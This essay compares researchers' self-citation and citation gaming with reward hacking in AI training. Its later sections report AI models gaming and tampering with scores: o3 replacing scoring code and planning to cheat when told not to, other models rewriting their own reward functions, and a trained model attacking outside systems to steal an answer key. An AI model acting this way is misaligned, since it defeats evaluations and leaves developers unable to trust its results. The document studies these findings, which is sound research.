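Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) adds that the flagged papers had fewer readers despite their extra citations, and that they mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers. Barnett's explanation is that customers who buy a paper get citations as part of the deal.

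Being flagged by the model does not prove that a paper is fraudulent. The model flagged more than 250,000 papers in a larger set of 2.6 million cancer studies, but QUT (2026), Barnett's university, said only that paper mills "may have" produced them. Adam Day, founder of the research data company Clear Skies, objects that earlier work found the model flagging genuine papers, and that nobody knows how much this affected the citation results. Barnett replies that some flagged papers may be genuine but that the sample is too large for this to change the overall pattern.

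A large sample helps with random mistakes, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike and hide part of any difference, but not with systematic ones. If the model tends to flag genuine papers that have formulaic abstracts and cover fashionable topics, those papers might attract many citations and cite one another for good reasons. The low readership is harder to explain this way, since papers on a fashionable topic ought to attract readers as well. It makes citation trading more plausible, but we still can't tell from it how many of the 4,085 papers came from mills.

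### Whether excluding self-citations causes the shift

These studies show that citation rings, coercion and paper mills exist and that excluding self-citations would not remove them, but none shows that the exclusion drives researchers to these practices. A proper test of that would compare researchers before and after an assessor stopped counting self-citations, preferably alongside a similar group whose assessor made no change.

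Excluding self-citations would probably shift some gaming to other methods, such as citation rings and paper mills, but not all of it. Self-citation is easy and needs no accomplice, while a ring requires trust, a paper mill requires money, and both carry a greater risk of disgrace. Some people who would add a few references to their own papers would stop rather than try another method if that no longer helped them. Other kinds of gaming can also occur without exclusion, since the Google Scholar experiments worked on a service that counted self-citations.

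### Better metrics or less reliance on them

Ioannidis and Maniadis want assessors to fight gamed metrics with better ones. They would combine field-adjusted citation figures with signs of gaming, such as a low ratio of citations to the square of the h-index, and with records of good practice, such as sharing data and registering study plans in advance. To show why a single check is not enough, they describe a hypothetical heart researcher whose self-citation share is 16%, close to the middle of the field. The same researcher publishes at an extraordinary rate and gets many citations from an apparent citation ring.

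Each added indicator could also become a target. Ioannidis and Maniadis acknowledge this about statements of who did what on a paper, because authors can falsify these as easily as the author list. Some targets are less harmful than others, though, since scientists who share usable data only to improve a score still make the data available.

Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) followed 278 authors linked to an authorship-selling network that investigators had exposed in 2022. More than 90% kept publishing, and 23% were linked to a grant. Their later work may have been honest, but McIntosh argues that funders should examine authorship patterns and networks before awarding money.

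Clarivate, which publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, excluded about 2,400 people from its 2025 edition and kept about 6,900. It had excluded more than 1,000 in 2023, according to an article posted by NYU. Stricter screening may account for part of the increase. Woelert thinks universities should rely much less on citations, and argues that a citation is evidence of influence only if the citing author has read and considered the work, which many evidently don't do. Screening can't solve this problem, and Woelert expects AI-written papers to make it worse.

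The Italian findings of Baccini and colleagues give some support to the case for giving citations less weight. If citation clubs contributed to the rise the study measured, excluding self-citations would have dealt with only part of the problem. But promotions of unproductive scholars fell after Italy adopted its thresholds. Universities that give citations less weight would also have to rely more on the judgement of committees, which the thresholds were meant to restrain.

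## How far self-citation resembles reward tampering in AI

### A shared name for both problems

Self-citation and reward tampering both raise a score without serving the purpose behind it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of problem "proxy failure". In its account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy, and the pressure to raise the proxy weakens its link to the goal. In colonial Hanoi, for instance, officials who wanted fewer rats paid for rat tails, and some residents began breeding rats. The paper's examples include both publication metrics in science and reward tampering in AI.

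They expect this pressure wherever feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. Promotion by citation thresholds meets both conditions, since a researcher can add a reference without improving the research. Neither condition requires an intention to deceive. A process that tries options at random and keeps whatever scores well will also find the easy ways to raise the proxy, so the account covers AI training as well as researchers who game citations deliberately.

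The category is broad enough to include drug addiction and animal courtship, so membership in it is weak evidence that two cases are alike. In the AI case, John and colleagues also treat possible outcomes as the agents and the AI's architecture as the regulator, whereas a comparison with self-citation needs the AI model to be the agent and its developers to be the regulator.

AI safety writers use academic metrics as illustrations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used citation counts in a paper about value alignment, and the EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law gives the hypothetical example of researchers who split one paper into three because their university promotes people by number of papers. A limited search of the web and preprints found no AI safety text that uses self-citation this way.

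### How the parts correspond

| Role | Academic assessment | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Good research | The task the designers intended |
| Proxy | h-index | Reward |
| Agent | Researcher | AI model |
| Overseer | Committee or evaluation agency | Developers |
| What the agent controls | Reference lists | Actions and outputs |

The h-index is less like reward than it first appears. A researcher can look up their h-index and want it to be higher. In training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, and this need not produce a model that seeks reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective exactly, because its capacity and data are limited and the optimization is imperfect.

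OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for the narrower case in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A researcher who adds self-citations to pass a threshold resembles a reward-seeker, unlike one who cites their own work out of habit, though both may end up with the same h-index.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law applies

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart:

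- **Regressional:** Selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the score.
- **Extremal:** Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the normal relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** The regulator intervenes to raise the score, and the intervention itself breaks the relationship.
- **Adversarial:** An agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the relationship.

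Self-citation without any strategy behind it belongs to the regressional variant, as part of the discrepancy ξ in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model.

The causal variant would apply if a university noticed that its best scientists were highly cited and told everybody to cite themselves more. Citations would rise, but the research would be no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Selecting answers that it scores highly then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats this as causal because length and quality share a cause, but neither produces the other.

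Strategic self-citation fits the adversarial variant, and in particular what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The regulator offers an incentive that adds the metric to the agent's existing goals:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The agent then finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored or assumed to be constant. In Italy, self-citations had always contributed to citation counts, but the habilitation gave researchers a new reason to cite themselves more. The equation also allows for a modest response, because researchers keep their old goals, such as writing good papers and earning colleagues' respect.

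The same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on the role of the person who does it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades. This is causal if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom somebody else is assessing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a further special case, in which the correlation breaks down because part of the objective amplifies itself. Self-citation would be an example if it reliably attracted citations from others, but there is conflicting evidence on whether it does.

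### Testing self-citation against the kinds of tampering

In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and an algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the process that produces the reward into a rule, the data fed into it, and the feedback people use to train or update it. Interfering with the rule or the feedback is called reward function tampering, and interfering with the data is called input tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts tampering with gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the rule without interfering with the process.

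Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward is

reward = a × diamonds + b × rocks

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The rule starts with these values swapped, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also switch the values itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes reward sets both a and b to 1, then collects both diamonds and rocks.

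A citation count can take the same form:

score = citations from others + w × self-citations

Italy's research evaluation agency counted self-citations when it scored researchers. Those who cited themselves more raised their scores without changing the scoring rule, so this was specification gaming rather than reward tampering.

Reward function tampering would mean interfering with w, for example by pressing the agency to keep w at 1 when the agency wanted to exclude self-citations. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding a correction as tampering, as well as changing the rule directly. A candidate who pressured a committee member or a reviewer would be interfering with the human judgement behind the score, which is closer to tampering with feedback.

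Self-citation by serving professors could also raise the Italian thresholds. But this gave candidates no incentive to cite themselves, because a higher threshold doesn't help someone who still has to clear it.

Input tampering is harder to rule out, even though the paper really was cited and the database records this correctly. Everitt and colleagues would count an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera as tampering, even if the camera accurately shows the picture. Their test is whether the agent has changed the relationship between the data and the task-relevant facts beyond its "intended range of variation". An unnecessary self-citation resembles the picture in that the record is accurate but gives a misleading impression of how useful the work was.

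How closely self-citation resembles reward tampering therefore depends on what the assessor intended. Assessors know that authors cite themselves, and the Italian agency chose to count it, so ordinary rates fall within the intended range. A reference list filled with the author's irrelevant papers arguably falls outside it. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, so there is no sharp boundary between the two. Ordinary self-citation is closer to simple specification gaming, but heavy padding comes closer to input tampering.

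Fabricated citing papers are a clearer case. In the Spanish experiment, Google Scholar recorded citations from an author who did not exist. This resembles a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, in which a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without making the journey. Coerced citations also corrupt the data, because the record does not show that the citing author acted under pressure.

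Everitt and colleagues propose ways to remove the incentive to tamper. One is to have an agent judge future outcomes by its current rule, so that it gains nothing by changing the rule later. They acknowledge that this does not solve the problem of writing a good rule, and ordinary self-citation is mostly an example of that problem.

### Gaming and tampering by AI models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that its experiments were unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because the models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, documented such manipulation in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave frontier models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the timing of its program or replaced the scoring code, which is reward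 tampering. In others, it found the stored answer and submitted it, which is closer to specification gaming.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, HCAST. On another set, RE-Bench, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests this may be partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Italian researchers were in a similar position once the ministry published its criteria.

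Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. With so few runs, METR could have missed a small effect. o3 did not seem to misunderstand what users wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

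Reward hacking remains common in newer models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a later METR report in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted it in about 80% of runs on one group of tasks. The survey's evidence is mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often. In two comparisons they generally did, though not in every model family, while a third showed the opposite.

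A 2024 experiment suggests that learning to game a score can lead to tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes how Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of test runs, although nobody had trained them to do so. The review cautions that the series of tasks was artificial and that such conditions may not arise naturally.

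*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used more realistic tasks. The researchers trained a large model on 80 environments from the company's real training work that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model was willing to tamper with its reward and attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key. The model never made such attacks before this training. Where there was no obvious grader, the trained model seemed to behave well. The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows what can happen when developers don't prevent reward hacking, not what usually happens.

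There is little evidence of a similar progression among researchers, since self-citation is only weakly related to retraction. This is possibly because assessors openly allow self-citation, so doing it doesn't accustom anyone to breaking rules. A technique in AI called inoculation prompting is similar. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. According to Rogero, this has had some success in limiting the spread to other bad behaviour, but the technique has gaps and nobody understands well why it works.

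### AI models that judge their own answers

A closer parallel to self-citation arises when developers use language models to grade the answers of language models, including their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The main measure of bias was

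bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a list of grading criteria. It was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Unlike studies of self-citation, this design can separate bias from merit, because the other judges ranked the same answer and its quality therefore cannot explain the gap. The gap does overstate the bias, since the other judges also promoted their own answers and so pushed everyone else's down. If all eight judges were equally biased, each moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places, and this side effect accounts for the rest of the 1.22-place gap.

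The models had no apparent reason to favour themselves, since they gained nothing from the rankings. Telling them who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 0.09 places, which is also evidence against deliberate favouritism. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that judges prefer text in a familiar style. The closest academic parallel is therefore a researcher who habitually cites the work they know best. The bias would become more like strategic self-citation if developers used a model's own judgements as its training reward, because training would then reinforce whatever the model tended to approve of.

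Evaluators can exclude a model's verdicts on its own answers, just as assessors can subtract a researcher's self-citations, but this may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that never score their own output, and cites earlier studies in which judges favoured models from the same family. This resembles the citations given as favours between colleagues, which remain after self-citations are subtracted. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families.

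### Where the cases differ

Much self-citation is proper, whereas a model asked to write a fast program has no honest reason to alter the timer. But this is a difference between gaming a metric and tampering with it, and gaming by AI also has grey areas. METR found it "surprisingly ambiguous" what counts as reward hacking, and noted that distinguishing a clever solution from a cheat often takes expert knowledge. An assessor has much the same difficulty with a long list of self-citations that all look relevant.

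Successful tampering can also raise a score far more than self-citation can. One of o3's exploits gave it a perfect score on every problem with almost no work. A researcher acting alone can't easily add more than a point or two to their h-index. An assessor can still learn something about the research from an h-index that includes some self-citation, but can't learn anything about the program from a score produced by a replaced scorer.

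Researchers also act under professional norms, and anyone can read their reference lists. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward, including cheating that nobody noticed. In a rough comparison of people and models on the same tasks, METR paid human testers for high scores but knows of only one case in which a person cheated as the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them, so the comparison may make people look more honest than they were.

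The contrast is only partial. A university that promotes high scorers also favours whatever habits raised their scores, even if nobody adopted those habits on purpose. Models also learn something about norms, as o3's answers about its own plan show, but this knowledge did not reliably stop o3 from cheating.

Punishment can backfire in both settings by teaching agents to hide what they do. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may encourage subtler cheating, and suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and then fixing them. Excluding self-citations is a similar fix, because it removes the gain without accusing anyone. Punishing researchers with unusually high self-citation rates would give them a reason to join citation rings instead.

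Self-citation inflation and reward tampering differ most in what an overseer can undo. An assessor who finds that self-citations have distorted the h-index can recalculate it for every candidate from the same records. This won't reverse past promotions, but it corrects the measure for the next decision. Developers can also rescore a model's old answers, but the faulty rewards have already shaped the model, and new scores won't change it without further training. Even that may not be enough, since Denison and colleagues found that retraining models not to game their tasks did not eliminate reward tampering.
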